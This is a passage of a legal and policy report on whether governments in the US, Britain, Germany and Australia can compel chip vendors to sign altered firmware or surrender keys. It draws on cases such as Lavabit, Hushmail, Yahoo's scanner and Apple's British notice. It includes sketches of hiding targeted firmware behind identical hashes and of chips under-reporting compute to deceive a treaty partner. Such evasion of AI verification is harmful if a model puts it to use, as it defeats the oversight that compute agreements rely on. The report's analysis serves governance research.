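An older version of FISA's business-records provision let the government ask the surveillance court for "any tangible thing" relevant to certain investigations. A government lawyer might argue that this phrase covers a storage device that already holds source code or a signing key. But that version expired in March 2020, except for investigations that had already begun or that concern earlier offences. The current version covers only transport carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental companies.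 ODNI counted three orders under the whole provision in 2025.

### The car that could no longer call for help

The Ninth Circuit's 2003 decision in *Company v. United States* is the most useful public ruling on these clauses. The FBI wanted to listen to conversations in a car with a built-in system that let the driver call for help through a microphone and cellular connection. It obtained orders under the Wiretap Act that required the company running the system to open the line.

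The company argued that the Wiretap Act didn't apply to it, but the Ninth Circuit held that the company was an "other person" under the Act because it provided a service to the driver and was in a unique position to help with the interception. A vendor that sends firmware updates to a data centre and monitors its chips would fit this description quite well.

The company still won, two votes to one, because the FBI's listening disabled the service. If the driver pressed the emergency button or the airbags went off, the system would only produce a tone on the line the FBI was already using, and company staff probably wouldn't hear it. The majority held that completely shutting down a service could not count as a minimum of interference.

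This ruling would help a vendor resist a surveillance order that stopped a customer's chip from working. It would help less against firmware that copied data without affecting performance. A customer who had bought a verification chip could argue that false reports ruin the service as thoroughly as a blocked emergency call, because the chip's whole purpose is to report accurately. That seems a reasonable extension of the ruling, but it is untested. The Ninth Circuit's decisions also don't bind the FISA court, although FISA uses the same "minimum of interference" wording as the statute in the ruling.

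### Section 702 and who counts as a provider

Section 702 gave the government a way to demand help without a separate court order for each target. Congress added it to FISA in 2008 for surveillance of foreigners outside the United States. Each year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification with rules for choosing targets and handling the information to the surveillance court. Once the court approves it, they send companies written orders to assist, called directives. The judges don't receive information about the particular people the agencies will target, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026). ODNI estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

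The agencies must be seeking foreign intelligence, but the target doesn't have to be a foreign power or a suspected spy. FISA's definition of foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to US national defence or foreign affairs. Details of a rival's AI training would probably qualify.

The government can issue directives only to an "electronic communication service provider". Before 2024, the term covered telephone companies, email and cloud services, and other communications businesses with access to people's messages. One company, whose name remains secret, argued that a service it offered fell outside the definition, and both the surveillance court and its appeals court agreed in heavily redacted opinions.

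Congress responded by widening the definition in April 2024. It now includes any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" electronic communications, except hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Brookings notes that Congress could have addressed only the service in the court case but chose much broader language. Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow the definition, but Congress dropped the narrower wording from the final version of that year's defence bill.

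In this case, a company resisted a directive and won, which is somewhat encouraging about the secret court. But Congress removed the company's defence soon afterwards, so the law looks less reliable as a lasting protection.

A data-centre operator clearly fits the new definition because it has physical access to servers that store and transmit communications. A company that only designs and sells chips is harder to include, because it may provide no service after the sale and have no access to the machines.

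Some AI chip vendors also run monitoring services, such as NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence. A vendor with such a service could be a "service provider", and the government could argue that being able to monitor or update a server remotely counts as "access to equipment". The vendor could reply that offering an update doesn't give it access, because the customer decides whether to install it. It would be easier to argue that AI servers are covered equipment, because the definition includes equipment that "may be used" to store or transmit communications, and AI servers can do both.

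A vendor might also run its monitoring through a separate company. FISA's immunity provisions, which shield assisting companies from certain lawsuits, define a provider to include its parents, subsidiaries and affiliates. The definition for Section 702 directives omits these related companies and extends only to a provider's officers, employees, custodians and agents. This suggests that a directive to a cloud subsidiary would not automatically bind the parent that holds the signing key, though the government might try to treat the parent as a provider in its own right.

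In the text reproduced by PolicyRisk, the immunity provisions define assistance to include "another form of assistance". That phrase could easily cover signing firmware, but it only determines which acts the company has immunity for, not which acts the government can compel.

### A repealed law with orders still in force

A sunset clause repealed Section 702 on 12 June 2026, along with the rest of Title VII of FISA. After two short extensions that spring, the House had voted down another on 11 June, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) reported.

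Section 702 surveillance has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders, authorisations and directives already in effect continue until they expire. The companies' protection from lawsuits and the surveillance court's power to enforce directives also continue until then. The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, so they last until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026).

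A company that stopped cooperating would risk fines that start at $250,000 a day, according to the Brennan Center. The Center also notes that when Yahoo refused a directive in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had lapsed, the court ordered it to comply. Congress has since strengthened the wording that keeps existing directives in force.

It's less clear what happens to a company that had no directive on 12 June. The government could argue that the March certification is an "authorisation" that still lets it issue new directives. A chip vendor that received its first directive after that date could argue that Congress preserved only directives that already existed. Outsiders don't know whether any chip vendor had a directive by then.

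Supporters of Section 702 want to restore it before the new Congress takes office in January 2027. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill. Representative Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, warned that Congress would otherwise pass "a very different 702" early in 2027. Demand Progress and 26 other groups signed a letter opposing the plan, which Demand Progress announced in *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). On 4 December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still described the law as lapsed and its inclusion in the defence bill as undecided.

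Most of the debate is about whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. A warrant requirement would not help a foreign state worried about its chips, but a change to the definition of a provider could matter much more. One bill in the current Congress, S. 3893, would both narrow that definition and add a warrant requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service.

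If Congress does not renew Section 702 and the certifications expire, the government will generally have to get a separate FISA order for each target. A little-used exception lets the President authorise surveillance without a court order for up to a year, if it is directed only at channels that foreign powers alone use, or at technical intelligence from property that a foreign power openly and exclusively controls. A foreign government's own data centre on American soil might qualify. But the Attorney General can use this exception to demand help only from communications carriers, which would leave out a typical chip vendor.

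### Chips in another country

None of these laws clearly authorises an order to alter a chip in a foreign data centre. FISA search orders cover searches in the United States, and ODNI says ordinary FISA surveillance orders also apply to targets there. Wiretap Act orders depend on the issuing court's territorial authority.

Section 702 comes closest because its targets are abroad. But the agencies collect the information through American companies, which the Congressional Research Service calls a form of domestic surveillance. If a rival's chips send location or performance data to their vendor's servers in California, a directive could plausibly require the vendor to hand over that data. The vendor could comply without changing anything on the chips. To make the vendor send the chips altered firmware, the government would have to argue that this was "assistance necessary" for collecting more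 data.

The rules for spying abroad come mainly from Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. It tells intelligence agencies what they may do and whose approval they need, but it doesn't give them power to make private companies help. It does let agencies contract with companies and hide the government's role in those contracts. An agency could therefore pay a willing vendor to sign a firmware image for a chip abroad, or use a flaw it had found itself, without a FISA order compelling assistance.

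On 6 June, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the surveillance gap that losing Section 702 would leave. A president could use such an order to widen what agencies may do on their own, but probably not to replace the legal duty that Section 702 placed on companies.

### The Defense Production Act

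If the US government found the surveillance laws too narrow, it might try the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law on industrial production. The Act lets the President require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to perform them ahead of other work. It applies to anyone he finds capable of doing the job. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically.

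Unlike FISA, the Act isn't restricted to communications companies, needs no surveillance target and doesn't require a judge's approval in advance. The government could present the altered firmware as a service it was buying from the vendor. A company that wilfully refused a valid order could be fined up to $10,000, or those responsible could be imprisoned for up to a year. The fine is small for a large chip vendor, but the prison term is a serious threat to its executives.

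The vendor would have a good objection, though, because the Act mainly serves to give government orders priority. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can normally reject an order for something it doesn't supply or that it makes only for its own use, and a chip vendor doesn't sell signatures on other people's firmware. The government could answer that the Act requires only that a company be capable of the work, and the Commerce Department can override the usual grounds for rejection.

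Another part of the Act, the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President require reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony when necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the Act. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. The government might similarly demand information about security flaws from a chip vendor, if it could connect the demand to a legitimate purpose under the Act. The power to demand information lasts for two years after the Act expires.

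In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted the AI company Anthropic to drop restrictions on using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove them. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then moved to label the company a supply-chain risk instead of using the Act, so the dispute produced no ruling on whether the government can use it to order changes to software.

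## Orders that made providers alter software or surrender keys

The disputes with Apple and Anthropic both ended before a court decided whether a company must change its software. Other providers have been made to alter software or surrender keys. Four cases are known in some detail: a German anonymity service in 2003, the Canadian email provider Hushmail in 2007, the American email provider Lavabit in 2013, and Yahoo in 2015. The evidence is strongest for the German service, whose operators published an account, and for Lavabit, whose case produced a detailed court opinion. The evidence for Yahoo comes mainly from anonymous former employees.

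### A logging function in published code

AN.ON was a publicly funded German project that let people browse the web anonymously. Users installed a free program called JAP, which encrypted their traffic and sent it through a chain of servers called mixes. The first mix had the user's internet address and the last mix had the address of the site the user wanted, but neither had both. The Technical University of Dresden developed the software, and the ULD, the data protection authority of the state of Schleswig-Holstein, handled the legal questions.

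In June 2003 police investigating a child pornography case asked the project to identify a JAP user. It had no such data. According to the operators' own account, *Report on the Criminal Justice Process against "AN.ON"* (Bäumler, Federrath and Golembiewski, 2003), an official then asked whether staff could identify future visitors to a particular web address. Staff said they could, but only with a judge's order. The project partners decided to cooperate with valid orders and wrote a tracing function into the mix software. Weimer (2003) dated this change to 27 June in a post to a security mailing list. The first court order to log anything arrived about a week later, in early July.

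Weimer also explained that the last mix compared each request with a pattern, logged any match under an ID number and sent that number back through the chain. The first mix then logged the same number next to the user's internet address, so anyone with both logs could identify the user. This was possible because the university ran both the first and last mix in the chain that most people used. If independent organisations had run the mixes, the police would have needed all of them to cooperate.

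Read literally, the order covered everyone who used one of JAP's main addresses until 2 October. The police named the address they wanted to watch only in their covering letter. The partners decided to log only visits to that address, but Weimer pointed out that the software would probably log every request if someone entered a pattern that matched everything.

AN.ON published its source code, and in August readers found a "crime detection" function in it. The operators had not announced the court order because German law generally forbids disclosing an ongoing investigation, but they later called their silence a mistake. During that silence, the project's website still carried a promise that not even the operators could tell which connection belonged to which user.

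The logging ran on the servers and had nothing to do with the compulsory update. Weimer and the operators both rejected the claim, made in some early coverage, that the update had put a back door in the program on users' own computers. Weimer also remarked that the project could have avoided the trouble by not publishing the code, and suspected that the project had published it on purpose. Outsiders wouldn't have the same chance to discover a change in a company's closed firmware.

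The ULD challenged the order and won. The lower court had relied on a provision for obtaining connection records that a provider already keeps. Future surveillance required a different provision, which covers only certain listed crimes. A higher court in Frankfurt suspended the order on 11 July, but because of a "technical mistake" the ULD didn't hear about it until 26 August. The project then switched off the logging, which had recorded a single visit.

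The police still got that record. On Saturday 30 August, officers went to the home of an institute director with a search order from the lower court, and the project handed it over under protest. The higher court cancelled the original order in September. In November it ruled that the search order had also been unlawful, according to the ULD's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2004* (2004). At the time of the report, the ULD had asked the police to delete the record but did not know whether they had.

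The court reasoned that a power to demand existing records did not oblige the provider to create new ones, which resembles the US rule on national security letters. But the ULD had to comply while it waited for a decision, because its complaint did not suspend the order. A chip vendor in that position might win its case after the government had already used the altered firmware.

The project also kept the tracing function to carry out orders made under the correct legal provision. AN.ON's *JAP and Crime Prevention* reports one such surveillance order in 2006, which covered a few web addresses and expired after a month.

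### Hushmail's two versions

Hushmail, a Vancouver company, sold browser-based encrypted email and promised that "not even a Hushmail employee with access to our servers" could read its users' messages. In 2007 an American steroid investigation cast doubt on that promise. A British Columbia court ordered the company to decrypt emails for US investigators, and it sent them 12 CDs of readable mail, according to Geist (2007), a law professor. The emails came from three accounts, and American officials obtained them through a mutual assistance treaty, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Such treaties let one country ask another to collect evidence, so a vendor's own courts may order it to help a foreign government.

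Hushmail had two versions, and both relied on a private key that the user unlocked with a passphrase. In the simpler version, the user's browser sent the passphrase to Hushmail's server, which unlocked the key and decrypted the mail. The company could capture a chosen user's passphrase by having the server keep a copy when that user logged in. Its chief technology officer, Brian Smith, told the journalist Kevin Poulsen that this version required more trust in the company's servers. In their emails, *Journalist's query* (Smith and Poulsen, 2007), they also discussed what a court order might require, and Smith stressed that the company must not take actions affecting users whom the order did not name.

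In the other version, Hushmail sent the browser a Java applet, a small program that did the encryption on the user's own computer. Users still had to trust the applet, even though this version looked safer. Singel (2007) reported in Wired that Hushmail later updated its explanation of its security and confirmed that it could eavesdrop on these users too if a court ordered it to. Smith said the company acted only on orders from the Supreme Court of British Columbia that named specific accounts.

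Smith wouldn't discuss the steroid case, so it's less clear what Hushmail did there. Markowitz (2007), in *Hushmail CTO interviewed*, took his hints to mean that the target had used the simpler version. The company might then have saved the passphrase, the decrypted mail or both. These accounts show that Hushmail decrypted three customers' mail under a court order and that it could have captured their passphrases, but not that it ever sent anyone an altered applet.

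An altered applet for one named customer would be much like a targeted update. Hushmail signed its applets, and a Slashdot commenter (2007) suggested that it destroy the signing key. If a court later forced Hushmail to produce an altered applet, it would have to sign with a new certificate, and users who had chosen to trust the old one would see an unexpected warning. A chip vendor could also destroy its key, but its chips would then reject every future update, including security fixes.

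### One key for 400,000 customers

Lavabit was a small email company run by its owner, Ladar Levison. On 28 June 2013 a magistrate judge authorised the FBI to install a device on its system that would record details of one customer's email in real time, such as senders, recipients and login times, but not the content of messages. The court kept the customer's name secret, but the title of Levison (2014), *Secrets, lies and Snowden's email*, connects the case to Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents about US surveillance.

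The device was useless without Lavabit's private keys because the company encrypted traffic between its servers and its customers. All of Lavabit's customers shared just five pairs of keys, one for each type of email connection it supported. The appeals court explained in *In re Under Seal* (Agee, 2014) that anyone with a private key could read traffic encrypted with it or impersonate Lavabit's server. Although the investigation concerned only one person, giving the FBI one key could affect more than 400,000 people.

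On 13 July, Levison offered a narrower solution in which Lavabit would collect the information on that one account itself for $2,000, plus $1,500 if the government wanted daily updates. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and would have had no way to check that a hostile company's data was accurate. It insisted on the keys, whereas in the Apple case it asked for custom software and raised the key as an alternative.

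A chip vendor that resists such orders might seem safer to a state that relies on its chips. But the vendor's resistance could give its home state a reason to demand the signing key, since officials wouldn't trust firmware the vendor had written reluctantly.

On 16 July the district court issued a warrant for the keys. Levison let the FBI install its device but objected that handing over the keys would compromise all secure communications on his network. The judge ordered him to hand them over anyway, accepting that the government would not collect all customers' data even though the keys would let it do so.

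Levison then gave the FBI an 11-page printout of the keys in tiny type, much of it illegible. On 5 August the judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 a day until he provided the keys in a usable electronic form. He did so two days later and closed the company. By then the government had lost six weeks of data. The appeals court's account doesn't indicate that the FBI read other customers' mail.

The appeals court upheld the penalties in April 2014 but, as Just Security pointed out, did not decide whether the surveillance statute lets a court demand encryption keys. The statute requires companies to help install the device, in wording much like FISA's assistance clauses. Lavabit argued on appeal that this requirement covers attaching the device but not making it work. The judges refused to consider the argument because Lavabit had not raised it in the lower court, where Levison had sometimes appeared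 without a lawyer.

The precedent behind the U.S. Department of Justice's footnote about Apple's signing key is therefore weaker than it might seem. A court did penalise a company until it surrendered its keys, but the appeals judges never ruled on the main legal objection. A large chip vendor with experienced lawyers would probably raise that objection at the start.

For months, the secrecy also kept customers from learning what the government had demanded. When Lavabit closed, Granick (2013) inferred from Levison's message that he had received a demand for user information and a gag order, but she didn't know that the government had demanded the keys. Levison told Democracy Now! that month that he couldn't discuss the alternative to closing. The public learned what had happened as courts unsealed documents and published the appeal ruling.

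### Yahoo's email scanner

On 4 October 2016, Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail Users* (2016) reported that Yahoo had written a program the year before to search all incoming email, across hundreds of millions of accounts, for a set of characters supplied by US intelligence officials. The program copied matching messages and stored them for officials to retrieve remotely. Reuters couldn't establish what Yahoo handed over, if anything.

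According to Reuters' sources, the classified demand went to Yahoo's lawyers. Chief executive Marissa Mayer and other executives decided to comply, partly because they thought they would lose a legal challenge. They asked Yahoo's email engineers to write the program without telling the security team. The security team found it in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had broken in.

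Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned. He told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails. Altered firmware might create a similar risk if a vendor wrote it in secret and skipped its usual security review.

According to *Yahoo denies surveillance claims amid privacy outcry* (2016), Yahoo called the Reuters report "misleading" and said it interpreted government requests narrowly. No published order confirms the account, and the legal basis is uncertain. One version of the Reuters story called the demand a "directive", the term used in Section 702, but another called it only a "demand". The details about the security team and Stamos's resignation make the story fairly credible, but it is much weaker evidence than a court record.

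If the account is right, a US intelligence demand led Yahoo to write new software. The published rulings on FISA leave open whether the law can require that. Some former officials and surveillance experts told Reuters they had never seen such a demand. Yahoo could have objected to writing a special program, much as Apple did the following year. But because Yahoo complied, the episode doesn't establish that the law required it to.

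The scanner checked everyone's incoming email but copied only the messages that contained the chosen characters. A chip vendor could similarly send every customer the same firmware image, with a hidden instruction that runs only on a few devices, selected by identifier. All the chips would then report the same hash, so comparing hashes would not reveal the targeting. But anyone who analysed the image on any chip might find the instruction.

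### Help without compulsion

The four providers faced different degrees of pressure. Lavabit gave up its keys only after a court imposed a daily penalty. Hushmail followed a court order. AN.ON wrote its tracing function before it received an order, then fought the order when it came. Yahoo received a secret demand and reportedly chose not to challenge it. Only Lavabit and AN.ON tested the government's legal power in court, and only AN.ON got a ruling on the main question.

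A company can also help a government voluntarily, because it agrees with the purpose, wants government contracts or would rather avoid a dispute. The main legal question is then whether the company is allowed to help. A government that secretly owns the company doesn't even need to ask. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and sold rigged machines to other governments. A state that relies on foreign chips could therefore examine every law that lets the maker's government compel help and still miss these two ways of getting a signature.

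### Would anyone know about a firmware order?

There is no well-known case in which a chip vendor signed altered firmware under a legal order. The order to Apple came close, but the government withdrew it before Apple signed anything. The four cases above involved email or web services, and as far as the evidence shows, the companies or operators made any changes on their own servers.

This is only weak evidence that no government has ever obtained such firmware. The AN.ON order came to light because the project published its source code. Hushmail's help appeared in court documents from a criminal case. Levison closed his company and fought in court. About 17 months after Yahoo's security team found the scanner, former employees talked to reporters.

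None of this would necessarily happen with a chip. Most vendors don't publish all their firmware, and an intelligence operation may never lead to a trial. A vendor that complied quietly would have no reason to shut down or appeal. It might need only a few engineers, and they could be punished for speaking if a gag order covered them. Routine cooperation can stay out of public view even when no intelligence agency is involved, as Apple's earlier help with locked iPhones did.

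The lack of a known case is some evidence against frequent use of secret firmware orders, at least if leaks are reasonably likely, but it is very weak evidence about whether a government has issued one or two. Suppose, for illustration, that each secret order independently had a 10% chance of becoming public. If governments had issued three, the chance that all three would still be secret would be 0.9³, or about 73%. If they had issued 30, the chance that all would still be secret would be about 4%.

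## British and Australian laws that expressly allow technical orders

American officials who want a company to change its software have had to rely on general phrases like "technical assistance", or on the All Writs Act. British and Australian laws expressly let the government order a company to build a capability it doesn't yet have, and forbid the company to reveal the order. The laws differ most in which companies they cover, and Australia's list fits a chip vendor much better than Britain's definition does.

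### A British notice and the warrant that uses it

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a technical capability notice requires a company to prepare to help investigators, and a later warrant names the target. *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the Act allows a Secretary of State, usually the Home Secretary, to issue a notice only if the minister considers it necessary to ensure that the company can assist with warrants or demands for communications data, and considers its requirements proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve the decision.

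A notice can impose only the obligations that regulations list. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* (2018) contain a schedule on equipment interference, the Act's term for state hacking of phones, computers and other devices. Under this schedule, a notice may require a company to maintain the capability for such interference and to develop or modify any systems needed for it. The company may also have to be able to send the authorities any data "required to secure equipment interference", if the notice specifies that type of data.

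The schedule doesn't mention firmware or signing keys, but the ability to sign a firmware image for one chosen serial number is, on any ordinary reading, a capability for interfering with equipment, and the signed image is data that the interference requires. The government could try to get the signing key under the same wording, but that would be harder to defend as proportionate because the key can sign firmware for every device that accepts its signatures.

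Suppose a notice has made a vendor build a tool that produces a signed image for any serial number, and MI5, the domestic security service, then gets a warrant to hack the server containing chip 1001. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016), a telecommunications operator that receives a copy of the warrant must take every reasonably practicable step that the authorities specify. This includes any step that would have been practicable if the operator had obeyed its notice. Apple's objection in 2016 that the software didn't exist would therefore be little use to a vendor under a British notice.

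The schedule has a limit much like FISA's, allowing interference only to obtain communications, equipment data or other information. It would cover firmware that secretly copied a rival's training data, but not firmware that only made a chip under-report its work.

### National security notices

A national security notice under the same Act has no such limit. It can require a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom to take any specified steps that the minister considers necessary for national security. These may include providing services that help an intelligence agency work "more securely or more effectively". The minister must again find the steps proportionate and get a Judicial Commissioner's approval. The Act treats anything the notice requires as lawful for all purposes, which would protect a vendor from customers' lawsuits in British courts, though probably not in foreign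 ones.

The main restriction on a national security notice is that the minister can't use it primarily to obtain something that requires a warrant. Hacking a customer's chip would normally require a warrant, so a notice would be a poor way to get into a foreign company's servers.

The restriction may not help if the chip's owner agrees to the plan. Suppose Britain had joined an AI agreement and wanted to hide computing work in a British data centre. The operator agrees to install firmware that counts only every other cycle, and the vendor receives a notice to sign it. Since the owner consents, the government could argue that this isn't hacking and needs no warrant. It would still have to persuade a Judicial Commissioner that deceiving a treaty partner was proportionate. No notice of this kind is known, but the British wording leaves more room for one than any American surveillance statute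 does.

### Is a chip vendor a "telecommunications operator"?

Both notices depend on the term "telecommunications operator", apart from a separate category for postal companies, and so does the duty to help with hacking warrants. The authorities may serve a copy of a warrant on anyone who might be able to help, but the Act requires only telecommunications operators to help.

A company is an operator if it offers a telecommunications service to people in the United Kingdom, or if it "controls or provides" a telecommunication system that is at least partly in the country or controlled from it. A telecommunication system exists to help transmit communications by electrical or electromagnetic energy, and includes the apparatus in it. The Act defines communications to include data of any description and signals that pass between machines or control them.

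An AI chip sold on its own is a doubtful fit, because it is built to calculate rather than transmit data. A vendor could say that it makes a component, while the data centre's owner provides the system. That argument is weaker for a vendor that also sells network cards and switches, which are built to carry data. The government could argue that selling this equipment amounts to providing a system, although the vendor would reply that "provides" means running it for customers.

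The government's best argument that a chip vendor is an operator rests on remote monitoring. If chips in a British data centre send their location and status to the vendor's servers, those messages are signals between machines, and the vendor controls at least one end of the link. The definition of a service also covers helping customers create, manage or store communications. A vendor that runs a fleet-monitoring service is plausibly an operator, but a company that designs a chip and has no further contact with it probably isn't. No published ruling has addressed either case.

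The regulations exempt an operator from the hacking schedule if it doesn't serve, or intend to serve, more than 10,000 persons. A vendor whose monitoring service has only a few hundred data-centre customers might therefore be exempt. But the threshold applies to the operator's telecommunications services, so a vendor that also ran a popular consumer service could lose the exemption.

Parliament widened the law in 2024. The definition of an operator now also covers a company whose system is entirely abroad, if someone else uses that system to serve people in the United Kingdom. A minister can also give one operator a notice to secure another operator's capability. The government said it wanted to reach every part of a company regardless of which entity ran the service. Keeping a signing key in a separate subsidiary would therefore protect a vendor less in Britain than under Section 702, though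 the subsidiary would still have to meet the definition of an operator itself.

For an American vendor, enforcement may matter more than the definition. A minister can send a technical capability notice abroad and require action there, but British courts can enforce it against a person outside the country only if it relates to interception or communications data, which excludes hacking warrants. Courts can also enforce the duty to help carry out a hacking warrant only against a person in the United Kingdom. A British court therefore couldn't compel a vendor with no presence in the country to sign firmware for a hacking operation, but this protection wouldn't cover a British vendor or, perhaps, a foreign vendor's British subsidiary.

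### Refusing a notice, or changing the product first

The minister must consult the company before giving it a notice, and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the likely number of users affected. A notice lasts two years unless the minister renews it. The company and its staff may not disclose that the notice exists, or what it requires, without the minister's permission.

A company that objects can refer the notice back to the minister and doesn't have to comply with the disputed part during the review, which has a standard period of 180 days. The minister must consult a technical board and a Judicial Commissioner, and can confirm the notice only if the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who oversees these powers, approves. The company is in a better position than the German data protection authority in the AN.ON case, which had to carry out an order while challenging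 it.

Since 2024 the company has also been barred, during a review, from changing the services in question in any way that would reduce its ability to help. A vendor therefore couldn't respond to a notice by quickly releasing firmware that left it unable to comply on its own, for example by requiring outside parties to sign every update.

The 2024 changes also created a notification notice, which requires a company to tell the minister about certain product changes a reasonable time before making them. It applies only to operators that already help, or have helped, with orders under the Act. The company must keep this notice secret too, but no Judicial Commissioner has to approve it. techUK's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing* says the Home Office told industry that it could not use the requirement to block a change. It could still use the warning to prepare a technical capability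 notice, which would have much the same effect. Regulations made in 2025 exempt changes that repair software defects without altering the software's intended functions, so a vendor can fix an ordinary security hole without telling the minister first.

### The notice to Apple

Only one technical capability notice has led to a public court case. The Washington Post reported on 7 February 2025 that the Home Secretary had served it on Apple the month before. The notice reportedly demanded access to encrypted material that Apple's users anywhere in the world had stored in iCloud, the company's online storage service.

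The dispute centred on Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that creates and keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Apple never holds those keys, so it can't read the data even under a valid warrant. Later in February, Apple began withdrawing the feature from British users instead of weakening it, but left it available elsewhere.

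Apple also took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted the tribunal to keep the existence of the first hearing secret. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Singh and Johnson (2025) called that a "truly extraordinary step" and refused. In April 2025 they also rejected the government's request to keep Apple's name and the subject of the case secret. Neither side had confirmed the notice at that stage, and the judges avoided confirming it too.

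The demand annoyed US officials. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, wrote that she had not known about it before the press reports. Britain and the United States share intelligence unusually closely, so her letter suggests that such an order could stay hidden from a rival for a long time. In August 2025, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.

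On 1 October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new notice in September, this time limited to British users. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* points out that "British users" could mean citizens, residents or anyone inside the country. On 6 October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances", according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

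Apple filed a second claim in July 2026. The government still refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. In February, the UK's information regulator had allowed the Home Office to give the same response to a freedom of information request, in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

On 19 November 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. In their ruling, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) listed press reports that cited Home Office sources and senior British officials. The government's witness said that officials had never confirmed a notice and that an investigation had identified no government source, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). But the judges inferred that the government had authorised the press briefings. The government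 had also let Apple brief members of the US administration. By then, anyone with even a passing interest in the subject knew about the notice, according to Crane's (2026) summary of the ruling, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*.

The notice's contents remain secret. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that publishing them, along with all the evidence, would damage national security. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties are aiming for a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. Apple disputes whether the Act lets the government regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with privacy more than its purpose requires. Both questions would matter greatly to a chip vendor, particularly one whose product was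 itself a security feature.

The ruling is a smaller defeat for official secrecy than it may look. In 2025 the tribunal said it had to accept the minister's view of the national security risk unless that view was irrational or legally flawed. The government lost in 2026 largely because its own people seem to have talked to newspapers. If a vendor received a notice about a few hundred chips and nobody leaked it, the same judges might well keep its existence secret.

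Britain's demand to Apple concerned data in iCloud, and there is no report that Britain asked the company to sign altered firmware for anyone's phone. Court documents seen by Computer Weekly describe a duty to provide iCloud data and to remove Apple's encryption where "reasonably practicable". The tribunal was preparing to hear the related case on assumed facts, so even these details are not an official admission. The case shows that the government has used its power to demand a technical capability from a major foreign company, but it doesn't show how far that power extends to devices themselves.

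Apple could respond by switching off a feature, which its customers noticed immediately, but a similar response would also be awkward for the vendor of a verification chip. If the vendor withdrew attestation from chips in one country, the relying state would notice too, and would probably treat the withdrawal as a breach of the agreement. Open withdrawal is therefore a useful warning, but it also gives the maker state a reason to insist that the vendor keep providing attestation and comply quietly.

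### Australia's three instruments

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 created three legal instruments for getting technical help from companies. They differ in who can issue them and whether the company has to comply.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Must the company comply? | Can it cover a new capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | Head of an intelligence or police agency | No | Yes, if the company agrees |
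| Technical assistance notice | Head of the domestic security service (ASIO) or of a police agency | Yes | No, only help the company can already give |
| Technical capability notice | Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | Yes | Yes, but not a new ability to remove encryption or other electronic protection |

The middle instrument, the technical assistance notice, may be the most useful for firmware. A vendor already signs images for every release, so an agency that had written the altered firmware itself could argue that it was asking only for something the vendor could already do. If the vendor's engineers had to design the firmware, the agency would face less legal risk using a technical capability notice, which involves two ministers and normally a 28-day consultation.

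The acts that agencies can ask for would cover much of this work. They include providing technical information, installing or testing software, helping to modify or develop a technology, and facilitating access to a device. "Technical information" could plausibly include source code or a description of a flaw. It might even include a signing key, although other limits in the Act would make that demand hard to defend.

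Unlike in Britain, neither compulsory notice needs a judge's approval. An agency that would need a warrant to search a computer or intercept its traffic still needs one, and the notice makes the company help carry out the warrant. A company can challenge a notice in court on limited grounds. If it faces a technical capability notice, it can also ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former judge.

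A company that disobeys risks a civil penalty, which was about A$10 million when Parliament passed the Act. It has a defence if complying would mean doing something in another country that breaks that country's law. This could matter a great deal to a foreign vendor, because a state that joined an AI agreement could make it illegal for its companies to tamper with verification chips. Disclosing a notice without authorisation can bring up to five years in prison. Companies may publish the number of notices they have received over a period of at least six months, but not the details.

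### Makers of components and suppliers of updates

The Australian Act lists the companies it covers by what they do, and it covers far more than telephone companies. It includes anyone who makes or supplies components for customer equipment likely to be used in Australia. It also includes companies that make or supply data processing devices, which very likely include AI chips and servers containing them. Companies that develop, supply or update software are covered if the software can run on equipment likely to be connected to an Australian network.

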